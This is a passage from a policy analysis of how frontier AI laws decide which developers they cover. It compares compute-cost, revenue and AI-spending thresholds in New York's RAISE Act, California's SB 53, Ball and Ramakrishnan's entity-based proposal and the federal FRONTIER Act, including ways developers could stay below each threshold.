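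DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, provided the best-known example of the difference. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this much as New York's act does, multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, but many commentators treated it as the full cost of building a rival to the best American models.

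V3's training used only about 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the 10^26 threshold. If a company had used as many chip-hours to distill someone else's frontier model, the cost would have exceeded the $5 million threshold for distilled models at $2 per chip-hour, but would have been only $4.9 million at $1.75.

### Ways to stay below the line

**Dividing training into stages.** The original act did not define "final training run", and months can pass between pre-training and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Denain and Wu count all these stages together, and a court would probably have done the same, since the phrase is obviously meant to exclude experiments. But a developer could have argued that only the last stage was final. Under that reading, a developer that spent $300 million on pre-training and $60 million on reinforcement learning would have had a compute cost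 of $60 million.

Later stages of training can use far less compute than earlier ones. OpenAI made its early reasoning models by training existing models further, and Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% of the original model's compute. The bill's first two prints avoided the problem by counting all compute used in training, and the 10^26 threshold avoided it because it was not limited to the final run.

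Interrupted runs raise a similar difficulty. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so if a run fails after two months, they can restart from the last good copy. Those two months contributed to the finished model and ought to count toward its training cost, but a developer might have called them a separate, failed run.

Training costs can fall for reasons other than avoidance. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

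The largest gap in the original RAISE Act was probably its lack of a separate test for fine-tuned models, which SB 1047 had. A company could have downloaded an open-weight model that cost $300 million to train and spent $80 million training it further. Even if the result was a frontier model, the company itself would have spent only $80 million, too little to make it a large developer. The distillation rule would not have applied either, because a distilled model had to be smaller than its teacher, and further training normally leaves a model the same size.

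A developer would have gained nothing by doing this with its own $300 million model, since it would already have been a large developer. If the first version had cost $90 million and the further training another $90 million, the developer's status would have depended on whether the two runs produced one model or two.

The act mostly stopped companies from avoiding the test by having another company do the training. Renting chips from a cloud company would not normally have made the cloud company the trainer, because the customer designs and directs the run. If a contractor did train the model, the contractor would have been the large developer until it transferred all its rights to the customer.

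Two companies might instead have split the cost of a $120 million model so that neither spent more than $100 million. The New York State Senate's signed text defined a person to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the two companies would have counted as one person that had spent $120 million. The definition was weaker against sister companies that each distilled models independently, because the original act had no affiliate rule.

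**Choosing favourable prices.** The act prevented a developer from using its own discount, the cheapest quote it could find, or a foreign price. But the price depended on the date training began, which the developer chose. When prices were rising, it could have lowered its measured cost by starting early. According to SemiAnalysis, longer H100 contracts that cost $1.45 to $2.00 an hour in December 2025 cost $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026. A developer could have begun training on a few chips in December and done most of the work in the spring, with all of it counted at December's price. The attorney general could have called that unreasonable, but only after finding out about it.

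### The records a regulator would need

The original act required large developers to keep their safety protocols and test results for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years. It did not require records of compute or cost. A company that had judged itself to be below the line had no duty to keep records at all. To check that judgement, the attorney general would have needed:

- the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and the number format, for every stage of training
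- the developer's count of operations and how it made the count
- a history of the saved weights, showing which earlier runs and outside models contributed to the finished one
- the prices the developer averaged, where they came from, and evidence of when training began
- contracts showing who directed the training, who paid for it and who holds the rights

Most developers probably have this information in engineering logs, invoices and contracts, so requiring them to keep it would cost them little. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona to help estimate how many chips trained GPT-4.5, but the highest training cost consistent with its figures is about nine times the lowest. This estimate is precise enough to show that OpenAI spent more than $100 million, but a similar estimate could not disprove another company's claim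 to have spent $95 million.

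## Why did revenue replace spending, and who does that leave out?

New York took its revenue test from California as part of a much larger block of text. Revenue is far easier to check than the cost of a training run, because an attorney general who doubts a company's figure can ask for its accounts. That would have been a sensible reason to drop the spending test, but there is little sign that it was New York's reason.

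### Ten days in December

The original RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul in December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it. A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can agree to sign it if legislators promise to change it early in the next session through a "chapter amendment". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes Hochul as an active user of this procedure.

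On December 9, Hochul sent back a copy of the RAISE Act with the whole text crossed out. The replacement was almost word for word California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). It therefore included California's test for a large frontier developer, which is gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates. One person who had seen the document said the message to legislators was "take it or leave it" (Lapowsky, *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*).

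The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won some changes. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline for incident reports (Hochul had proposed 15 days, as in California) and the requirement to describe safety plans in detail. They also got a new state office with broader authority than California's, and higher fines for repeat violations. They lost the spending test and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, and the amended act that followed in March kept the revenue test as she first proposed it.

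### Stated reasons and guesses

Hochul explained her decision in what the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 lists as Approval Memorandum 76. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She listed what legislators had agreed to clarify, including standard criteria for safety frameworks, the 72-hour deadline, the new office, and incident reports about models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. Neither revenue nor spending appears in the long passages that Davis Wright Tremaine and Berman and Oberfield quote from the memorandum. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) presents the alignment with California as the answer to her complaint about specificity, but this is the law firm's own interpretation.

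Hochul gave a clearer reason in her press release, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She said that the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Axios reports that industry lobbyists had argued for uniform state bills to give companies certainty, and Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology trade group, welcomed the result as "reducing patchwork policy". These reasons for copying California would have supported a spending test equally well if SB 53 had contained one.

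Some opponents had attacked the spending test itself. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 190 organisations, complained in its leaflet *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* that the bill ignored what models could do and covered developers "solely on the basis of expenditure on compute". That criticism is fair, but revenue is even less closely tied to a model's abilities than spending is. The leaflet also said that the bill would regulate anyone who spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model, when it would cover a developer only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total. According to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*, Jack Clark of Anthropic worried about smaller companies too, and Gounardes replied that the bill was aimed only at the largest. Some of the pressure to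 protect small companies may therefore have come from a misreading of whom the bill covered.

Commentators have offered political explanations for Hochul's changes. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running advertisements against Bores's congressional campaign the same week Hochul sent her changes. An anonymous source told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, pointed to recent fundraisers for Hochul by Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill. San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future also donated to her re-election campaign.

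The evidence for these explanations is mostly timing. Bores had also held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul, whose spokesperson told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions." Lapowsky's sources added that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the original bill's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul's proposal went further than the state's technology lobby had asked. Lobbying plausibly explains why she moved towards California's law, but no public evidence shows that anyone compared revenue with spending before choosing revenue.

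### The case for revenue

Revenue is easier to measure and check than spending. Every company already calculates its revenue for tax, and listed companies publish audited figures. Calculating revenue doesn't require anyone to choose a cloud price or decide which training run was final. A developer with revenue far below $500 million can tell that it is under the threshold without hiring a lawyer, and an outsider can often check.

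Revenue is also a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance. Suppose writing a framework, assessing risks and filing reports costs $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The revenue test excuses companies with little income to pay for safety staff, even if they spent too much on training to be excused under the original spending test.

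With one test across states, a company can decide once a year whether it is large and apply the answer in California, New York and Illinois. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, this should ease some of the difficulty of complying in several states. OpenAI and Anthropic later testified for the Illinois bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that OpenAI said it wanted a national standard that focused on the most capable models and let smaller companies grow.

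The revenue test also has the advantage that falling compute prices do not loosen it. Under the original act, a model that Google trained with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million would not have counted as a frontier model. Under the amended act it would, and Google's parent company has ample revenue to meet the test. The amendment therefore widened the class of large developers for rich companies that train efficiently. Morrison Foerster describes the amendment as narrowing the class, which is true for companies with little revenue.

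### Adding up a group's revenue

Under the affiliate rule, a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a separate subsidiary.

1. Identify the person or company that trained the frontier model, or began to. This is the frontier developer.
2. Find every person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. Control can run through a chain of intermediate companies.
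3. Add the developer's gross revenues for the preceding calendar year to those of all these affiliates.
4. If the total is more than $500 million, the developer is a large frontier developer.

Suppose a laboratory has $20 million in revenue and a subsidiary with $40 million. A holding company with no revenue of its own owns 60% of the laboratory's voting shares and all of a retailer with $450 million in revenue. The holding company controls both the laboratory and the retailer, so their combined revenue, including the subsidiary's, is $510 million, and the laboratory is a large developer. A technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns another 30% of the laboratory, but its revenue doesn't count unless that stake gives it control.

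The rule adds companies' revenue together but does not impose the duties on all of them. The retailer does not have to write a safety framework, because it has not trained a frontier model.

The act refers to what the companies "collectively had" but doesn't specify how to treat sales between affiliates. If the retailer pays the laboratory $15 million for its models, adding the companies' revenues still gives $510 million, but consolidated accounts, which remove sales within a group, would give $495 million.

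What counts as control is also unclear, because the New York State Senate's text of the amended act uses control to define an affiliate but does not define control. A company that owns most of another's voting shares clearly controls it. A company with 35% of the votes may also have control if the other shareholders are scattered, or if a contract lets it appoint most of the board. The Department of Financial Services, which administers the act, also administers New York's Insurance Law, which presumes control at 10% of voting shares. If the department used its power to make rules for the AI act to adopt the same presumption, the revenue of many minority investors could start to count, and several well-funded start-ups would become large developers.

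New York will have some information to check ownership. A privately held large frontier developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. But a company files these details only if it already considers itself large, so the filings will not help the state find a developer that has wrongly left out an affiliate.

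### Last year's money

Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer's status can change only on January 1. Revenue from 2026 determines which developers count as large when New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

This delays the heavier duties for a company that grows quickly. A start-up might earn $50 million in 2027, release a very capable model in January 2028 and take in $500 million by the end of March. It would stay in the lighter tier until January 1, 2029, nine months after passing the threshold and almost a year after releasing the model. A company that grows more slowly would wait longer. A laboratory whose revenue triples every year from $20 million earns $540 million in its fourth year and becomes a large developer at the start of its fifth. Under the original act, a company could have become a large developer as soon as it had trained its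 first frontier model, before it had sold anything.

Because of the same delay, a company whose revenue collapses still counts as a large developer for the rest of the year. This does little harm beyond some unnecessary paperwork.

The annual figure gives companies stability, and most can anticipate the change. But the duties begin on January 1, when a company near the threshold may not have closed or audited its books for the year. Many companies also have financial years that do not match the calendar year. Alibaba's ends in March, so its audited annual revenue never covers exactly the period in the test, although Alibaba is large enough that this makes no difference.

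### Which organisations pass the test?

The table below applies the revenue test to some well-known AI developers. It assumes that each has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, which is not certain for all of them.

| Developer | Whose revenue counts | Above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its own | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's, about $400 billion in 2025 | Yes |
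| Meta | Its own, about $200 billion in 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX's and that of Elon Musk's other controlled companies | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Its own, over $130 billion a year | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Its own and that of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Unclear |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | Its own, unless an investor has control | Unclear |
| Z.ai and MiniMax | Their own | Not on 2025 figures |
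| Safe Superintelligence | Its own | Very probably not |

xAI shows how little a laboratory's own sales matter once it belongs to a larger group. SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet, bought xAI in February 2026. The purchase probably did not change xAI's position under the test, because Elon Musk already controlled both companies and their revenue would have counted together anyway. An independent laboratory with an identical model and the same sales could fall well below the threshold.

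Anthropic is the best-known example of the minority-investor rule. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in it without taking control, so their revenue does not count toward the $500 million threshold. Anthropic's own revenue is now far above that, but a few years ago the rule would have mattered. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million during 2023. It spent more than four times that on compute and infrastructure the same year. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of its time. If that model had been above the compute line, a revenue test would have placed Anthropic in the lighter tier. The model was probably below the line, since it came out almost a year before Grok 3, but the example still shows how far revenue can trail behind technical progress.

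Safe Superintelligence is a more extreme case. When the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues started the company in 2024, they said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. Investment is not revenue, so a laboratory that keeps to such a plan can remain in the lighter tier indefinitely. Interest on its cash might count, however, because the act does not define gross revenues. At early 2026 rental prices for H100s, $3 billion would pay for about fifteen training runs of 10^26 operations, not counting the research behind them. The company has not disclosed whether it has begun such a run.

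### Did the change let Chinese developers off?

City & State reported that a spending test would have covered AI companies in countries like China, where they tend to have lower revenue. One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul's proposal, "They just let China off the hook." The original act's distillation rule was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models partly on the outputs of larger ones.

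The source probably overstated the loss, because the original act was unlikely to cover DeepSeek either. At V3's training cost of about $5.6 million, the company would have needed eighteen distilled frontier models to pass the $100 million total. The AI Alliance's opposite complaint, that the spending test would burden American companies while leaving out smaller foreign ones, was closer to the truth for an efficient developer like DeepSeek.

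V3 was far below the amended act's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A company whose models all stay below that threshold has no duties in New York, even if it has as much revenue as Alibaba.

For companies that do cross the line, whether they count as large depends on who owns them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund that manages billions of dollars, so the fund's revenue counts as well. A fund that manages $8 billion and charges 1% of assets plus 20% of gains would bring in $560 million in a year with a 30% return and $240 million in a year with a 10% return. DeepSeek could therefore become a large frontier developer after a good year for Chinese shares and stop being one after a poor year, without any change in its models.

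The revenue Moonshot AI would count depends on whether Alibaba controls it. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company, a share that later investments have probably diluted. If that stake gave Alibaba control, Moonshot would count more than $130 billion of Alibaba's revenue, and otherwise none. Z.ai and MiniMax each had revenue of roughly $100 million or less in 2025, but both were growing fast and their 2026 figures could be quite different.

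### How much does the gap matter?

For now, the revenue test probably captures most frontier developers. Frontier models are expensive to train and serve, and the leading laboratories either have large revenues or belong to corporate groups that do. The exceptions will matter more as compute gets cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations can already cost less than $60 million, which many start-ups could raise from investors before they sell anything.

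The greater weakness is that revenue measures how much a developer sells, while several of the dangers these laws address do not depend on sales. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a laboratory can lose control of a model it uses only for its own research. New York requires large frontier developers to describe how they handle both problems, but a laboratory that does not release its best model is especially likely to earn too little revenue for the requirement to apply.

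Revenue is a better measure of possible harm when the danger comes from customers misusing a model, because more sales usually mean more users. Even then it is a rough measure, because a developer that gives its model away may have millions of users and almost no revenue.

A $500 million revenue threshold is defensible if the law aims to spare companies that cannot afford a safety plan, though it also exempts lower-revenue laboratories with billions in the bank. It does not suit a law meant to cover every organisation that can build a dangerous model, and even a lower threshold would miss a laboratory with no revenue.

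### What smaller frontier developers still owe

Under New York's act, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has the lighter duties on transparency reports, incident reports and false statements. If it removes sensitive details from its transparency report, it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification. A laboratory that uses its model only internally does not have to publish one, although it must still report incidents.

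The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear how New York would enforce the lighter duties. The attorney general might use the state's Executive Law, which lets her office seek a court order against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, but a single concealed incident might not be enough. Her new AI unit may have to settle this. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) says the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy.

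### Who has registered?

Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to register in New York. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but does not report that either has registered. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company. An EconoTimes article published a week after the portal opened names no registrants.

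The act sets no date for the department's first public list of registrants. A company's absence from the list will be harder to interpret than its presence, because the company may have revenue below $500 million, may never have trained a model above 10^26 operations, or may have failed to register.

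## Would counting all AI development spending work better?

The original RAISE Act counted only the compute for final training runs, and the amended act counts revenue. A law could instead count everything an organisation spends on developing AI, including experiments, failed runs, data and researchers' salaries. A laboratory with no customers still has to pay for these, so this test could cover well-funded laboratories that a revenue test misses. The FRONTIER Act would put such a test into federal law, but it adds a revenue condition that would exempt some of those laboratories.

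### The case for regulating organisations

The fullest defence of the idea is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ball is a policy analyst who had joined the White House's science office by the time the paper came out, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They argue that a frontier AI law should apply to an organisation because of its own characteristics, such as its yearly research spending, rather than the properties of one of its models.

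Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. It also did better the longer it had to think, but the computation a model uses to answer questions is not training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although they think its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

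Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that any definition of training compute will last. Developers now train models on synthetic data, and a law has to specify whether the compute that produced the data counts. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, all the compute used to run them might count as training. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is covered because the first one helped invent its design. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions have answers, but they expect states to answer them differently and developers to aim just below whatever threshold results.

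Counting all AI development spending avoids several of these questions. Spending on synthetic data, crashed training runs and uninformative experiments all counts, so nobody has to assign it to a particular model. This measure also avoids the disputes over what counted as the "final training run" in New York's original act.

Another part of the argument is that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that reviews its riskiest decisions. A developer might also own two models that could be more dangerous together than either is alone, such as one that can act on its own but knows little about biological weapons and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products change constantly and can quickly become risky if the bank's procedures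 fail. American regulators oversee banks largely as institutions but approve medicines one at a time, because a medicine changes little after it leaves the factory.

This supports organisation-wide duties, but these don't require a spending test. California's SB 53 starts from a compute threshold, yet the safety framework it requires must also cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such mixed designs a sensible intermediate step.

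### A threshold of $1 billion a year

The paper's sample wording for a law would cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work on advanced models, trained on large and varied data, with the aim of matching or exceeding human abilities across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The wording includes no compute threshold or revenue condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer it only as an illustration and say that legislators could choose another amount, count only compute, or combine several conditions.

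If planned spending counted, a new laboratory with a first-year budget of $1.2 billion would be covered from its first day, before it had trained or sold anything. But planned spending is easier to dispute than invoiced spending, and a company could keep its official budget at $990 million to stay under the threshold, then raise it later in the year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. The second, which worries them more, is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. They concede that regulating the largest organisations would then not be enough, and that they have no very good answer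 for the rest. They still think regulating the largest would be necessary, because the newest dangers would probably appear there first.

### The view from California's advisers

An expert working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 considered the same choice and was more sceptical than Ball and Ramakrishnan of measuring the developer. It published its final report in June 2025, a few weeks before their paper, and neither is a reply to the other.

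The group's general advice was to match the threshold to the law's purpose. A limit on revenue or staff numbers may suit a law that aims to protect start-ups. Results of tests for dangerous abilities are a closer fit for a law that aims to prevent misuse, and the number of people who use a model may be a closer fit for one that aims to prevent widespread disruption.

It argued that general measures of a developer's size were usually a poor choice for frontier AI because they can miss small organisations that build very influential models, such as DeepSeek, and catch large, established companies that are only trying AI out. Measuring spending on frontier AI research largely solves the second problem, since a supermarket chain experimenting with AI will not spend $1 billion a year on it. It does not solve the first, because an efficient developer can have a small research budget as well as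 a small staff.

The working group was also skeptical of cost measures and warned that monetary cost is hard to compare between developers. It advised against using training compute alone but suggested it as an easy first filter to identify developers that deserve a closer look.

The group proposed three checks for any threshold: advance notice, ease of measurement and outside verification. California's yearly review of its definitions uses similar ones, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. AI development spending does fairly well on advance notice because companies budget ahead. It does worse on ease of measurement because companies have to divide shared costs, and worst on outside verification because private companies rarely publish their research spending and listed ones seldom report AI spending separately.

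In principle, the group was more hopeful about thresholds based on tests of a model's dangerous abilities or on its actual effects, but it doubted that the available tests were reliable enough. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, goes further and asks Congress to order a regularly updated definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already raised a serious problem with this approach. If a developer takes on legal duties when it discovers that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to test for danger, an incentive that a spending threshold doesn't create. The public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers, so a law that discouraged testing could do real harm.

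### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold and sorts the developers that meet it into three tiers. The lowest tier covers every frontier developer, as in the state acts. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and on "AI-related development expenditures", both totaled over the preceding 36 months for the developer and its affiliates.

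| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

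An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while the independent verifier assesses whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier must report at least every six months.

The bill is stricter on small developers than the state acts are in one respect. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, applies to every frontier developer, not only large ones. The Secretary of Commerce could also temporarily stop any frontier developer from training or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

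The $1 billion threshold covers three years, so a developer that spends $334 million a year meets it. That is about a third of the yearly amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. The revenue condition is lower still, at about $17 million a year.

The bill applies both conditions on the first day of every month. Suppose that several years after it becomes law, a new laboratory opens in January and spends $100 million a month. By the end of October it has spent $1 billion, so it meets the spending condition on November 1. If its revenue has also passed $50 million, it becomes a large developer that day and has 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. Under the state acts, a developer's status can change only in January.

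The monthly check does require companies near a threshold to keep their figures up to date. Ball's own model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), is slower. It gives a developer 120 days after its audited accounts first show that it has reached the threshold. Audited figures are harder to dispute, but they can arrive more than a year after the spending.

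### Where the spending test came from

The bill's sponsors first proposed a revenue test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much longer discussion draft for comment on June 4, 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), used the same test for a large frontier developer as the state acts, over $500 million in yearly revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also required more than $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer at all.

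That addition would have exempted a laboratory with no revenue from every duty in the draft, whatever models it had trained. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act no longer had a revenue condition for the lowest tier. It moved the $50 million figure to the large tier, where it now covers three years instead of one, and dropped the $500 million test.

The sponsors did not explain the change when they introduced the bill. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, came closest in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), where he said that "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. But a $500 million revenue test also spares small companies, so his remark does not explain why a spending test is better.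 Another cosponsor, Scott Peters, said that researchers, experts and civil society groups had helped improve the draft, but he did not say which changes they had asked for.

Ball's model statute probably influenced the FRONTIER Act. It requires any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the preceding 36 months, including spending by affiliates, to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act uses the same amount and period, but Ball's statute has no revenue condition. It therefore also covers laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue, which are the kind a spending test is best at identifying.

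### Four developers under four tests

The table below applies four tests to invented companies. Each has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations and plans to spend as much this year as last year. The laboratory has no product. The retailer used new chips to train its model cheaply for its own business. The start-up has a few paying customers, and the market leader has many.

| | Laboratory | Retailer | Start-up | Market leader |
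|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, last three years | None | $40 billion | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Revenue, last year | None | $13 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |
| AI development spending, last three years | $3 billion | $600 million | $2.5 billion | $30 billion |
| AI development spending, last year | $1.5 billion | $200 million | $900 million | $14 billion |
| Compute cost of its model | $300 million | $80 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
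| **Original RAISE Act** | Large | No duties | Large | Large |
| **Revenue test (state acts)** | Lighter tier | Large | Lighter tier | Large |
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Large | Very large |

The market leader has heavy duties under all four tests, but no two tests cover the same group of companies.

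The laboratory has spent three times the amount that the FRONTIER Act requires for the large tier, but it stays in the lowest tier because the bill joins its two conditions with "and":

large = revenue over $50 million **and** spending of at least $1 billion

Under a revenue threshold, a developer with no revenue would not count as large, however much it spent. It could spend $30 billion, as much as the market leader, and still have no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence could be in a similar position.

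The revenue condition adds no protection for small companies, because the spending condition already excludes any developer that has spent less than $1 billion on AI. The sponsors may have wanted to wait to regulate developers until they had customers, but a developer can lose control of a model before selling access to it.

Replacing "and" with "or" would be a poor fix, because any frontier developer with revenue of about $17 million a year would count as large. Removing the revenue condition, as in Ball's statute, would make the laboratory count as large without changing how the other three companies are classified.

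Interest on the laboratory's savings could also change its tier. If its savings averaged $1.5 billion and earned 4%, it would receive $60 million a year, or $180 million over the three years. The bill, like New York's act, doesn't define "gross revenues". Company accounts usually list interest separately from revenue, but tax rules often include it in gross receipts. Whether interest counts hardly matters for a $500 million yearly test, but it could determine the laboratory's tier when the threshold is $50 million over three years.

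The retailer, by contrast, is a large frontier developer under the three state acts, but its $600 million in spending is too little for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and the summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. If that worked as intended, the retailer would no longer have to publish a safety framework anywhere in the United States. This may be reasonable for a company that trained one model for its own use, but it is harder to defend if the model is as capable as the start-up's, since the retailer has far more money for safety work.

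Adding up several years of spending makes a difference for the start-up. It spent $900 million last year, just under the sample trigger, but the $2.5 billion it spent over three years is well above the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a rival proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has no revenue condition. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. This resembles New York's original test but adds up all of a developer's training spending, so a company that trained two $70 million models in a year would be covered. It would also cover the laboratory if the $300 million run took place within the year. But it excludes spending on research that isn't training, so it would bring back arguments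 about which experiments count.

### Dividing shared costs

The FRONTIER Act counts money paid or incurred that is "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". The money counts whether the company's accounts treat it as an immediate expense or as an investment. The list leaves out the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be a large part of an AI company's spending. Developers therefore have to separate development costs from the cost of running models for customers, even though the same chips are often used for both.

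Suppose a company buys $2 billion worth of chips and uses them 40% of the time for research and 60% for customers. If it splits the price by hours of use, $800 million counts as development spending, which is below the threshold. If it instead splits the price by, say, the number of chips it had to buy for its largest training run, the figure might be $1.5 billion. The company may not know the shares when it buys the chips, but it needs a figure straight away for the monthly check.

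Ball's statute is meant to limit such arguments by counting only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development and excluding general overheads. This is simpler but less proportionate, because none of the $2 billion would count if research made up 40% of the use, and presumably all of it would at 60%. A company could therefore lower its total by running customer service on the same machines as its research.

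Counting purchases when the company pays for them also treats owners and renters differently. A developer that buys $1.2 billion of chips for research in January 2028 passes the spending threshold at the next monthly check. By February 2031, the purchase is more than 36 months old and drops out of the total. If the developer's other AI costs are $100 million a year, it leaves the large tier, even though the chips may still be training models. A developer that rents the same capacity for $400 million a year takes two and a half years to reach $1 billion and stays above it while it keeps renting. Spreading the price of chips over their working life would remove most of this difference.

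The bill also counts spending on all kinds of AI. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 federal law, covers most software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A carmaker that had spent $4 billion on self-driving software and then trained one general-purpose model above 10^26 operations for $60 million would be a large frontier developer, because the driving software counts towards the $1 billion threshold. The working group's complaint about established companies applies here too. Ball's statute avoids most of this problem by counting only frontier research.

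The affiliate rule seems to contain a drafting mistake. Each part of the definition refers to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, a parent company that owns a laboratory through a holding company is an affiliate, but one that owns the laboratory directly is not, so its revenue and spending would not count. A court would probably reject a reading that let companies avoid the rule by simplifying their structure, but the bill could easily use "directly or indirectly", as Ball's statute does. His version also defines control as holding 25% of voting interests or the right to appoint most of the board. That is clearer, but it would add a technology company's whole frontier AI budget to that of any start-up in which it held a quarter of the votes.

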